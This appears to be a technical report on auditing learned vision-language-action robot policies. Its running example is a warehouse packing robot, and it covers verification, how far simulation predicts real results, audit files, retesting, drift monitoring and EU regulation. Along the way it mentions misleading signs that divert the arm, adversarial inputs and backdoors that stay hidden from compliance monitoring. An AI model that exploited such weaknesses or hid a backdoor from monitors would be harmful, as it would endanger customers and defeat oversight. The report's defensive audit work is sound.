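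Proof tools also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, the winner had one result that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and the tool in fourth place had 94. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that a proof that is correct for exact numbers may not hold for the installed network, because computers round numbers differently.

A much faster verifier would still need a precise definition of *X*. For the packing robot, *X* should contain every camera image with a blue bottle somewhere in the bin, and nobody knows how to define that set mathematically. The proof would also have to cover a whole sequence of images and movements, which Liu and colleagues list as an open problem. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) also says that reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach, does not scale easily to robot policies built on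 transformers.

Verification is more promising for a small part of the robot. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use a large model to interpret the scene and the task, and pass its output to a small network that chooses the final action. The small network also receives a few measurements from dedicated safety sensors, so existing tools can check requirements such as staying inside the workspace. They tested the design in three simulated settings. Like the safety controller, the design deals with collisions and boundaries, but the robot can still put the wrong bottle in the box.

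### Whether simulation predicts the real robot

Most of the trials an assessor can run will be simulated, so she needs to know how well simulated results predict results on the real robot. Researchers often measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if simulation ranks the policies in the same order as real trials and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three simulators (SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM) with 1,115 trials on real arms. Hickok built a detailed copy of one real workplace and ran the same five policies there and on a real arm in surroundings that were not in the training data. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network as the simulator. The network generates the next camera image from the robot's last action, and a language model judges the result.

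| Simulator | Policies | Rank correlation with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 5 | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 5 | 0.70 |
| Hickok's copy of a workplace | 5 | 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.97 |

The first three figures are averages over several kinds of change, and they hide large differences. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials when the wording changed, but its correlation with them was zero when the lighting or image quality changed. Some of the disagreement may come from the small number of real trials. Each policy had five per task, or about 45 for each kind of change, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 15 percentage points either way.

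Earlier researchers had validated SIMPLER against real robots, but its result here was weak. Hickok takes this as evidence that a simulator's validity does not carry over to a new setup. His own simulator's perfect score therefore supports using it for his arm and similar tasks, but not for a warehouse.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their failure rates wrong. Hickok's simulation overstated the success of every policy, by 9 to 31 percentage points. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly higher scores in simulation. These errors hardly matter to a developer choosing the better of two models. But an operator who expects 5 failures in 100 picks would get 14 if the simulator overstated success by 9 points.

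There is less evidence on whether simulators predict harm. Peng and colleagues found only partial agreement between simulated and real tests of safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy may succeed just as often on real hardware even though an assumption behind its safety no longer holds. For example, a simulator may correctly show that the gripper lifts a bottle but not how much force cracks it. The best learned policies in Hickok's benchmark complete only about 61% of its tasks, and comparing policies that fail this often cannot show whether a simulator predicts an event that happens once in 10,000 picks.

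An assessor can use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes running a random selection of the simulated scenes on the real robot as well. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real success rate ≈ simulated rate over all scenes + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired scenes

A VLA might succeed in 95% of 5,000 simulated scenes. If 100 scenes are run both in simulation and at the real station, and it succeeds in 96 of them in simulation but 84 at the station, the simulation overstates success by 12 percentage points in those scenes. The estimated real success rate is then 95 − 12 = 83%. This estimate is more precise than one from the 100 real trials alone when the two results usually agree scene by scene, but the simulated trials add little or nothing when the results disagree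 at random.

Some companies put much more weight on simulation. VicOne's *Humanoid Robots Are Reaching the Tarmac* discusses a trial of humanoid cargo handlers at Tokyo's Haneda Airport. It argues that, for model-level failures, simulation is often the only accessible stage at which to intervene, because later corrections require more training. Early tests save time and prevent damage to equipment, but a developer can also retrain a model after a failed hardware trial, and the airport can restrict the robot's job in the meantime. VicOne, which itself tests robots in simulation, offers no comparison with real trials that would justify relying on simulation alone.

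### Open-ended tasks and narrower claims

If a policy accepts any instruction about any object, no feasible test can certify it as a whole. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a method that only submits inputs may have to try them all to prove a universal claim. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens. Random trials avoid this problem because they only estimate how often the policy fails, but they need a known range of situations to sample from.

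Narrower operating conditions provide that range. The packing robot's template allows only 400 instructions, one for each product, so a tester can try them all. The images still vary without limit, but they all come from fixed cameras at one station, so the assessor can sample them during real work. If staff check 30,000 picks over 30 days and find no mistakes, the operator can claim a failure rate of at most about 0.01% for these products at this station. The claim assumes that no attacker is present, and it must allow for picks that resemble one another.

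The claim holds only while the robot stays within those conditions. If a share *u* of picks falls outside them unnoticed, and every one of those picks might fail, then

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × p + u

If *p* is 0.01% and *u* is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.11%, eleven times the tested rate. A light sensor that stops the robot when a lamp fails, or a barcode check that rejects unlisted products, would then help more than another month of trials.

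Narrow conditions also remove some of the learned model's value, because the warehouse bought it to handle new products. The warehouse can recover some of that value by making a claim about products in general. If the assessor draws 300 products at random from the full catalogue and the robot handles all of them, it should fail on at most about 1% of the catalogue. The same limit applies to next month's arrivals if they resemble the present stock, which is doubtful if the warehouse starts selling glassware.

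No such catalogue exists for a household robot sold for any kitchen and any request. An assessor could still measure how often the robot breaks plates when loading three specified models of dishwasher, in kitchens drawn at random from the supplier's customers. For everything else the robot might do, she can report the failures she found but cannot put an upper limit on their rate.

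## What an audit of a learned policy must contain

An audit must establish that test results come from the model now on the robot, cover the work the robot does and are still current, because otherwise they don't help the operator. In 2021, before any model was called a VLA, *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* called for systematic audits of trained robot models because it is very hard to tell how closely such a model matches its developers' intentions.

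An auditor needs an exact baseline to compare the robot with. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) defines auditing as requiring a baseline set in advance, which can be a technical specification, a law or a voluntary principle. For the packing robot, it could be a claim that the operator and the supplier sign before the trials: "At station 4, with VLA version 2.2 and the 400 listed products, at most 0.01% of picks put a wrong item in the box, provided that nobody is attacking the robot."

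### The audit file for the packing robot

| Item | Question | Evidence | Who holds it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and operating conditions | What may the robot do, and where? | Product list, station plan, range of lighting, instruction template | Operator | The robot works outside these conditions, or nothing would stop it from doing so |
| Model version and origin | Which model is running, and who made each part? | Hashes of the weights, scaling ranges and settings; names of base models and contractors | Supplier, and operator for the installed copy | The tested and installed versions differ, or nobody can name the source of a part |
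| Training and fine-tuning data | Which situations did the model learn from? | List of datasets, counts by product and condition, a sample of demonstrations | Supplier, contractors, developers of base models | Training omitted an approved condition and no test covers it, or test scenes were in the training data |
| Behavioural test results | How often does the robot fail in ordinary work and under attack? | Test plan dated before the trials, all results, recordings | Whoever ran the tests | The upper bound on the failure rate exceeds the claim, or some results are missing |
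| Links between model outputs and hazards | How could a wrong output hurt someone, and what would prevent it? | List of hazards, with the barrier against each and its measured reliability | Company that installed the robot | A serious hazard has neither a barrier nor an acceptable tested rate |
| Safety-controller limits | Do the limits suit this arm and everything it may carry? | Measured stopping distances and contact forces, checksum of the settings | Installer and robot maker | A measurement exceeds its limit, or the VLA can pick up items that the limits did not allow for |
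| Input and action logs | Could an investigator replay a failure? | Images, instructions, joint measurements, random starting numbers, commands, stops, model version | Operator, often through the supplier's cloud | The auditor chooses a past pick and nobody can replay it |
| Incident response | Who acts when the robot fails, and how quickly? | Contacts, an earlier approved version to return to, record of a drill | Operator and supplier | Staff cannot stop the robot or restore the earlier version in the stated time |

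If the supplier provides no training records, the auditor should mark that item "not shown" instead of leaving it out. Gaps are likely because no single party holds all the records. ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, sometimes uses other companies' AI modules for central functions such as image processing. The Canton of Zurich and the University of Zurich studied its ANYmal robot in the Innovation Sandbox for AI. The resulting report, *Autonomous inspection robots*, calls third-party modules particularly hard to validate, trace and maintain.

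The behavioural results need the most detail. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists what a robustness test has to specify, and an entry for the packing robot might read as follows:

- **System:** VLA version 2.2 with the three cameras at station 4.
- **Expected behaviour:** the arm packs the right item or stops.
- **Disturbance:** one of the two lamps is off.
- **Procedure:** 300 picks, with products drawn at random from the list.
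- **Acceptance criterion:** no wrong item in the box, which supports a limit of about 1% in this light.

To link a model's output to a hazard, the auditor follows a mistake through the rest of the system. If the VLA makes 1,000 picks a day, 0.1% of them are wrong, and 2% of the wrong items are dangerous chemicals, the arm picks up a dangerous item by mistake about once every 50 days. A barcode scanner that catches 99% of wrong items would let one dangerous parcel through about every 14 years.

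That multiplication is valid only if the scanner's misses are unrelated to the VLA's mistakes. A bottle with its label hidden might cause both. If the scanner missed half of the wrong items for this reason, a dangerous parcel would leave the warehouse about every 100 days.

Errors also change as they pass from one component to the next. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over instead of keeping the car still. Pulling over is often sensible, so an auditor who examined the planner alone might have approved it.

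Logs make it possible to replay such a chain of events, but camera images take up a lot of space. If each of the packing robot's three cameras saves a 100-kilobyte image twice a second, the robot produces about 52 gigabytes a day and 19 terabytes a year. Innovation Sandbox for AI gives log retention periods of six months under the EU's AI Act and one year under its Machinery Regulation. An operator could save the images from every stop and every known failure, plus a random sample of other picks, because some failures go unnoticed when they happen.

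Eide and Holt also want logs to reveal tampering. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash in the next one, unless they can rewrite all the later entries too.

### What an auditor can conclude with different access

An auditor may have access only to the running robot, to the model's outputs as well, or also to its weights and training records.

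| Access | What she can do | What she can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Arrange scenes, give instructions and watch | How often the whole robot fails in such scenes | Which component caused a failure, and how close the successful picks came to failing |
| Model's outputs | Enter recorded or altered images and read the resulting commands | Whether the model caused a failure, and which changes to an image alter its choice | What would happen after a wrong movement |
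| Weights and training records | Compute adversarial inputs, check hashes, inspect the vision encoder, study the demonstrations | Which version she tested, which conditions the training omitted, and how the model withstands a well-equipped attacker | Whether it has a well-hidden backdoor, and how it behaves in scenes unlike those she tested |

Running 300 trials on the robot itself takes five hours if staff need a minute to reset each scene. With access to the policy's outputs, the auditor can test it on thousands of recorded images overnight. She can also enter the same image 100 times with different random seeds. If the commands lead to the blue bottle 98 times and to the green one twice, she has found a weakness that she would probably have missed in a single trial.

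Recorded images do not change in response to the VLA's commands. If the VLA outputs a wrong movement, the next image still shows the arm where it was during the original pick. The auditor therefore needs a simulator or the real robot to find out whether the VLA would have corrected itself.

An auditor who has the weights and training records still needs the other kinds of access, because those records and weights cannot show what the gripper does to a glass bottle. The weights and training records matter most when the claim covers attackers, who may have the weights of a closely related model. For a claim about ordinary picking errors, she can learn a great deal from the running robot and the model's outputs, and the training records would mainly help her choose which situations to test.

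### Published attempts to audit robots against the AI Act

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) presents an audit framework for robots that clean hospital ventilation systems. These robots learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. The framework turns legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into specific audit criteria. Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped improve the system when the audit started early in development.

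They also concluded that existing audit methods are insufficient for such robots, because those methods were designed mainly for software and for models that learn from labelled examples. Much of a robot's compliance evidence may come from simulation, which does not guarantee safety in a real ventilation duct. Simulators also have a mixed record in tests of VLAs.

The Zurich study of ANYmal examined legal and management questions and did not test the robot's behaviour. Its checklist pairs the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems with similar duties in the Machinery Regulation. For example, it pairs "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" with the machinery rule on protection against corruption. According to the study, that rule means a machine must not become hazardous when someone gains access to it, lawfully or unlawfully.

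A manufacturer who used one penetration test as evidence of compliance with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act would leave the model untested. The study does not recommend this. It says only that following the Regulation at least partly fulfils some of the Act's duties, and it lists no equivalent in the Regulation for the Act's duties on training data or monitoring after sale.

The study also considers an argument that ANYmal is not a high-risk system. According to this argument, the robot's learned obstacle avoidance does not ensure a safety function because nobody can currently verify that it is safe, so the rule that would require an outside assessment does not apply. If regulators accepted this, a manufacturer could avoid an assessment because its model was too hard to assess. The Zurich team calls the case against a high-risk classification "not very robust" and recommends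 meeting the stricter requirements if the Machinery Regulation applies to the robot anyway.

Two other projects have turned the law into practical checks. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) applies its framework to an AI system in the car industry and matches each legal duty to a technical or organisational control. *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice* describes a project in which the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and its partner ARENA2036 worked with 15 companies on AI and robots. Such work helps a manufacturer decide what evidence to collect. But as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* points out, legal instruments alone do not specify a robustness audit in enough detail to carry it out. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the 0.01% in the packing robot's claim has to come from an assessment of the consequences of a wrong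 pick.

### Changes that require a retest

An audit result applies to one combination of model, robot and surroundings. A change requires at least a partial retest if it can alter what the model receives, what it outputs or what effect those outputs have. A new password for the fleet manager doesn't require a retest, but a new camera driver might, because it could compress images differently and so change the VLA's input.

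| Change | What it can alter | How to compare it with the approved version |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Commands for the same image | Run recorded picks through both versions, then use the real robot where they differ |
| New camera or camera position | Images | Photograph the same scenes both ways and compare the commands |
| New gripper | Effect of the same commands | Repeat the tests of grip, drops and contact force on the real robot |
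| New prompt or instruction template | Instruction | Run recorded images with both wordings |
| New task | What counts as a correct result | No approved version exists, so test the task as new |
| New site | Images, people nearby and the consequences of a mistake | Let the VLA compute commands while staff do the packing, then supervise a trial |

The comparison rests on a simple inequality. Every scene in which the new version fails is one where the old version also failed or one where it succeeded. Therefore

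p_new ≤ p_old + d

where *p_old* and *p_new* are the two failure rates, and *d* is the share of scenes in which the old version succeeds and the new one fails. If the approved version's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and 3,000 paired trials contain no scene where only the new version fails, then *d* is at most 0.1%. The new version's limit is 0.11%, eleven times the old one. To keep the limit near 0.01%, the assessor needs about as many comparisons as there were trials in the original test.

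Recorded picks make it practical to compare the new weights with the old ones. If a pick has 20 action chunks and the VLA computes ten chunks a second, one computer can run 30,000 recorded picks in about 17 hours. The new weights will change nearly every command slightly, so the assessor sets a tolerance in advance, such as requiring the gripper to head for the same item and end within three millimetres of its old position.

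If the new version never heads for a different item in those 30,000 picks, the limit on wrong picks is about 0.02%. That figure is the sum of two limits, each with 95% confidence, so it has at least 90% confidence. But it assumes that heading for the right item in the recorded images leads to packing it, and small differences between commands can accumulate over a real pick. The assessor therefore runs real trials in the scenes outside the tolerance, a random sample of the rest, and every scene that caused a confirmed failure in the past. Eide and Holt would require trials in that last group for any recertification.

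Some models change too often for a separate approval each time. ANYmal receives updates every quarter, and a supplier whose model learns from live operations may retrain more often. For systems that keep learning, Eide and Holt suggest approving a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. The packing robot's supplier might get approval to add recordings of new products each month if it keeps the same design and passes the comparison before every release. That approval would not cover a change of base model.

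### Drift and continuous compliance

The robot's surroundings can change even when nobody updates the system. Innovation Sandbox for AI lists lighting, weather, dirt and structural changes to a plant as causes of drift. An operator can watch for drift by comparing recent images with those from the approved tests, and by counting the robot's stops, its repeated grasps and the wrong items detected at the barcode scanner.

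Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more problems. If the scanner normally finds an average of one wrong item a day, and mistakes are independent, an alarm set at five or more would go off by chance about once in 273 days. If deeper shadow raised the average to six a day, the alarm would have a 71% chance of going off on the first day and a 98% chance within three days. The count excludes wrong items that the scanner misses.

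Eide and Holt turn this kind of monitoring into a general proposal for continuous compliance, which they published in November 2026. It builds on their earlier *ARC* (2026), which calls itself a proposal for testing and comment, not a recognised compliance mechanism. They treat the conditions and behaviour covered by certification as a region *B* and the robot's present state as a point *S(t)*. Compliance is then the distance between them:

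Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region. Eide and Holt track changes in the model, its tested abilities, its performance at work and the robot's surroundings. If the robot's behaviour gets worse, the operator restricts what it may do or suspends it. If the surroundings have changed, the certificate no longer covers them, and the operator has to seek recertification or revise the operating conditions.

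Restrictions would take effect automatically once monitoring confirmed a problem, but only people could widen the robot's permissions. A suspended robot would regain its permissions in stages. At first, a person would have to approve each consequential action. A supervised trial and an audit of the cause would follow. Eide and Holt include this staged return because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

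Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can compute the distance in the formula as a single number and that monitoring has to rely on indirect measures. They offer no tested thresholds or error rates, and they call the lack of empirical validation the most important gap in their proposal. Their company, Wybe Labs, develops governance tools for autonomous systems and would benefit if operators had to monitor robots in this way. A small distance also doesn't show that the approved model was good. If auditors approved a VLA that already contained a backdoor, the distance stays at zero until the trigger appears.

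The specification ETSI TS 104008 also sets out a method for continuously auditing AI systems in general. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, helped write the specification. According to the institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the method converts legal requirements into measurable criteria and collects evidence automatically throughout a system's life. People would still have to decide to measure the packing robot's wrong picks.

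### Certificates that attackers can outdate

A certificate can lose its value even if the robot and the warehouse stay the same. Mayoral-Vilches (July 2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI systems that find and exploit software flaws undermine certificates under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A product must have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, and he reads the law as requiring a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If an AI agent finds a flaw a week after the product goes on sale, the certificate remains valid even though the product is now easy to attack.

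He cites a dataset of 3,549 exploited flaws in which the median time between disclosure and the first known exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The dataset omits flaws that nobody exploited, and he notes that most of the drop came before capable AI agents existed. It is good evidence that yearly checks are too slow for flaws that attackers want to use, but weaker evidence that AI agents caused the drop.

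His remedy is an AI agent that keeps testing and defending the product. In trials of Robot Immune System, a defence made by his own company, Alias Robotics, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives on a Unitree G1 humanoid without the defence and 14% with it. On a robotic lawnmower, the figures were 75% and 8%. These results come from Robot Immune System's own controlled evaluations, so other researchers would need to repeat them before a regulator relied on them.

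Mayoral-Vilches deliberately leaves out failures of AI models in the product being certified, but his argument applies to part of a model audit. The packing robot's rate of ordinary wrong picks should stay the same if the model, the robot and the work don't change, but its resistance to misleading signs can fall as soon as somebody publishes a better way to design such signs. The adversarial results in the audit file therefore need an expiry date, and a new attack on a similar model should prompt a retest even if nothing at the station has changed.

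### Secrecy, false assurance and the cost of retesting

Suppliers have reasons to keep weights and training records secret. Competitors could copy the weights, and attackers could use them to compute adversarial inputs, so each additional copy is a security risk. An auditor can avoid making copies by working on the supplier's computers, but the developers of the base models may not have agreed to an audit.

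*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* proposes audits based on zero-knowledge methods, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a supplier could prove that a model with a given hash got a given score on an agreed test. The proof would not show that the test suited the warehouse, and producing it for a model with billions of weights would probably take far more computing than running the model.

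A thick audit file can also give false assurance. A packing robot's file might fully document seven items but include only 30 test picks for the eighth, far too few to support the claim. Automated compliance checkers carry a similar risk. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 public tools that assess whether an AI system meets the AI Act. It considers users without legal expertise, who rely on a tool's report to choose safeguards. If the report omits a requirement, the people near the robot bear part of the risk. The first page of an audit certificate should therefore show the exact claim, the number of trials and the untested conditions.

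Retesting also takes time. If staff need ten seconds to check a pick, 30,000 picks take 83 hours, about half of one person's working month. A supplier that retrains monthly could not reasonably ask for this after each release. Checking 300 real picks after an overnight comparison would take 50 minutes.

Even a small retest can delay an urgent repair. If the supplier has a new version that follows misleading signs a quarter as often, keeping the old one until all the tests are complete may be more dangerous than switching early. The operator could install the new version at once for a short list of harmless products, have staff check every box, and restore the full list after the remaining trials.

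## What standards and law require, and who is able to audit

Warehouse operators are free to order audits that include the VLA. If they seldom do, either the rules do not require it or the people who commission and carry out audits leave the VLA out. New rules would help with the first problem, and better contracts and training would help with the second.

### What CISA and its partners ask for

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint advice for operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams and wastewater plants, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The agencies tell operators to include adversarial inputs and poisoned data in their threat models, log each AI component's inputs and outputs, and test AI on separate equipment before relying on it. They also recommend AI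 red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses.

An operator who follows this voluntary advice must check more than firmware and passwords. But the advice mentions red teaming in only one line, in an example about software that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. That software can only read plant data and make recommendations to staff, whereas the packing robot's VLA sends commands straight to the motion controller. The agencies also don't specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is acceptable. They do call it vital to know when an AI system gives wrong results and how its false alarms compare with the real problems it finds, which an operator can learn only by measuring.

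The agencies expected predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business offices, but a VLA puts a model descended from a language model in the control loop. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can produce plausible but false answers. The packing robot can follow this advice if its safety controller alone decides when the arm must stop, but a household robot cannot follow it if the robot has to judge whether two liquids are safe to mix.

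CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If this means a person must approve every command, it would keep most VLAs out of critical infrastructure, because nobody can approve 50 commands a second. The advice could also be read more loosely, so that a person approves each task and supervises the movements.

The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly suit IT, and they leave operators to judge whether a given standard fits their OT.

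### Whether IEC 62443 covers a learned model

The case that IEC 62443 already covers learned models rests on part 3-2, which covers risk assessment. An assessor lists the threats to each zone, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and compares the remaining risk with what the operator will tolerate. The procedure does not exclude threats that arrive through a camera. The assessor can write "A visitor puts up a misleading sign, and the arm packs a dangerous product" as easily as "An intruder changes the instruction in the fleet manager." Part 3-3 also requires a control system to validate the syntax and content of any input that directly affects its actions, and a camera image is such an input.

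The argument against relying on the standard to catch failures of learned models is that it gives auditors no suitable test. The usual input validation checks look for values outside the permitted range, invalid characters, missing data and inputs that are too long. A sharp photograph of a bin with a misleading sign behind it passes all of these checks. The standard also doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate for a model. For the risk assessment, the assessor needs trial results to estimate how likely the sign is to mislead the model, but the standard has no method for producing them.

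An operator can therefore use IEC 62443 to include the model in the audit, but has to find a test for it elsewhere. Failures that involve no attacker, such as a robot picking the wrong items after a moved shelf casts a shadow on the bin, remain outside the standard's scope.

### Three EU laws

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, covers hazards whether or not anyone caused them deliberately. According to a Japanese news item from HeadTopics, *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires that malicious interference with a machine's control system not lead to a hazardous situation. Perlo and colleagues quote another rule, under which machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space".

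An arm that swings into the aisle would break this second rule, but one that puts drain cleaner in a box meant for fruit juice might not, unless the manufacturer has defined the task as packing only what the customer ordered. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" describes a VLA whose weights stay fixed between updates.

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must do the assessment when self-evolving software based on machine learning performs a safety function. A learned detector that stops the arm when a person approaches would probably fall under this rule. The packing robot's VLA probably would not, because the safety controller performs the safety functions. Adding a good safety controller therefore makes the robot safer but also removes the main legal reason for an outsider to examine the VLA.

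The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and the other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act requires protection against unauthorised access and tampering, but sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong. According to an explanatory paragraph in the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of AI systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessment.

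Article 15 of the AI Act covers the model itself. A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Where appropriate, its provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model fail. These duties address the failures shown in experiments with stickers, signs and backdoors much more closely than anything in the other two laws does.

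| Law | What it requires of the model's behaviour | Who assesses | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | No hazard from malicious interference; self-evolving systems stay within their defined task and space | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body if machine learning performs a safety function | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No limit on errors; the risk assessment for high-risk AI includes attacks on the model | Usually the manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
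| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 for AI in products, but not directly for machinery |

### What changed for machinery in July 2026

The last row of the table reflects the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that national authorities were not ready to supervise assessments.

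They also moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act. Most of the Act, including Article 15, no longer applies directly to products on that list. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an independent explanation of the law, describes the protection as relocated, not dropped, which is a fair account of the aim. But from January 2027, robot manufacturers may have to comply with the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before its AI requirements apply.

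Even then, the new requirements will cover only high-risk AI. AI in a machine is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the machine and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of a safety component. The new definition covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not AI used solely for purposes such as automation or convenience that don't affect safety.

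The packing robot's VLA would probably not be high-risk, because the manufacturer may assess the packing station without an outside body. The supplier could also argue that the VLA only automates packing, though a critic could answer that a packing mistake might lead a customer to drink drain cleaner. Even if the critic were right, the first reason would still apply, so a model can be dangerous when it fails and not be subject to the requirements written for dangerous models.

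The Omnibus also leaves a gap in what companies must share with each other. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. In some cases, the original provider of an AI system must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. These duties would help an auditor a great deal, but Article 25 is not among the provisions the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules. A surgical robot is a medical device and stays on the original list, so its manufacturer may keep a right to information that the maker of a packing robot lacks.

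Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act would not be enough either. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This does not extend to accuracy or robustness, so it does not cover a robot's wrong picks in poor light.

### Which standards exist

Laws like these state what a product must achieve, and manufacturers usually show compliance by following a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose. In May 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers of AI-controlled machines that, until harmonised standards appear, they must assess risks against current technical standards. To avoid liability, they must also take account of the state of science and technology. Researchers have published many attacks on VLAs and planners, so a manufacturer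 who ignored them might struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen a misleading sign.

ISO 10218:2025 is in force and auditors can use it, but its rules on stops, speeds and forces do not include a method for measuring a learned policy's failure rate. Perlo and colleagues complain that even recent updates to robot standards do not address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning. They note that in May 2025 ISO announced plans for a standard on humanoid robots.

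ISO/IEC TS 22440 addresses the problem more directly. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been developing it to set requirements for AI in functional safety, following a 2024 technical report that only described the issues. It was still a draft in 2025, and publication alone would not make it a harmonised standard. Because it concerns functional safety, it would be more useful for a learned model that detects people than for a VLA that packs the wrong product.

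CISA and its partners list three documents on securing AI from ETSI, a European standards organisation: baseline security requirements (TS 104 223), a guide to applying them (TR 104 128) and a report on the data supply chain (TR 104 048). ETSI has since turned the baseline requirements into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements include security testing before release, preferably by independent testers who know AI, and an operator could cite them in a contract today. But ETSI wrote them for AI in general, so they do not cover a gripper, a stopping distance or a bin in shadow.

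None of these documents would let an auditor decide whether 12 diverted picks out of 50 is a pass or a fail, so the operator still has to set the pass/fail limit.

### Contracts that leave the model out

Suppose the operator orders a ten-day penetration test of the fleet manager, the network and the two controllers. A tester who notices that the arm follows printed signs may mention it, but she has no time to measure how often it happens and perhaps no permission to try. Her report can fulfil the contract without covering the VLA.

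CISA and its partners suggest contract terms that would help. Vendors should explain how AI is built into a product, list the software components, and identify where the models come from. The operator should control when AI features are on or off. The AI vendor should also tell customers if it finds indications that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This last term would require a supplier to tell customers if it discovered that its VLA follows instructions written on signs, even if the problem had no CVE number.

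These terms do not include access to the weights, and suppliers have reasons to refuse it. An operator with one packing station has little bargaining power with a company that sells the same model to hundreds of warehouses. A large retailer could demand that an independent auditor test the model on the supplier's computers, and smaller customers could benefit if the supplier shared the results with them.

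### Four companies and one wrong parcel

Responsibility for the packing robot is split between four companies. Suppose it sends drain cleaner to a customer who ordered juice:

- **The model supplier** knows how it trained the VLA but has never seen the warehouse.
- **The robot maker** built an arm that followed its commands accurately.
- **The integrator**, the company that assembled the station, set the limits on force and space, and the arm stayed within them.
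- **The operator** put drain cleaner in the same bin as juice.

Each company could show an auditor that its own part met the specification. The failure arose because nobody was responsible for asking what a wrong pick could do to a customer. CISA and its partners tell operators to define roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

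The Machinery Regulation names one responsible party, the manufacturer of the finished machine. For a station assembled from several products, this will often be the integrator. Anyone who later makes a substantial modification, which may be digital, takes over the manufacturer's duties for it. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to require further protective measures. New weights might qualify if they made the arm move outside its old limits, but probably not if they made the robot confuse two bottles slightly more often.

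The integrator is the natural party to commission the model audit, since it takes responsibility for the whole station. But it may have no right to see the VLA's training records, and after handover it may not learn that the operator has moved the shelves. The operator can learn of changes to both the station and the model, so it needs a contract requiring the supplier to announce new weights in advance.

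### Auditors trained in one discipline

Even a generous contract is of little use without people who can do the audit, and the skills it requires may be split among several specialties. An OT security auditor who can trace a path from the office network to a motor may never have designed a trial with a confidence interval. A functional-safety engineer can measure a stopping distance but may treat the VLA as just another source of commands. A machine-learning researcher can compute an adversarial sticker but may not know which movements could trap a hand.

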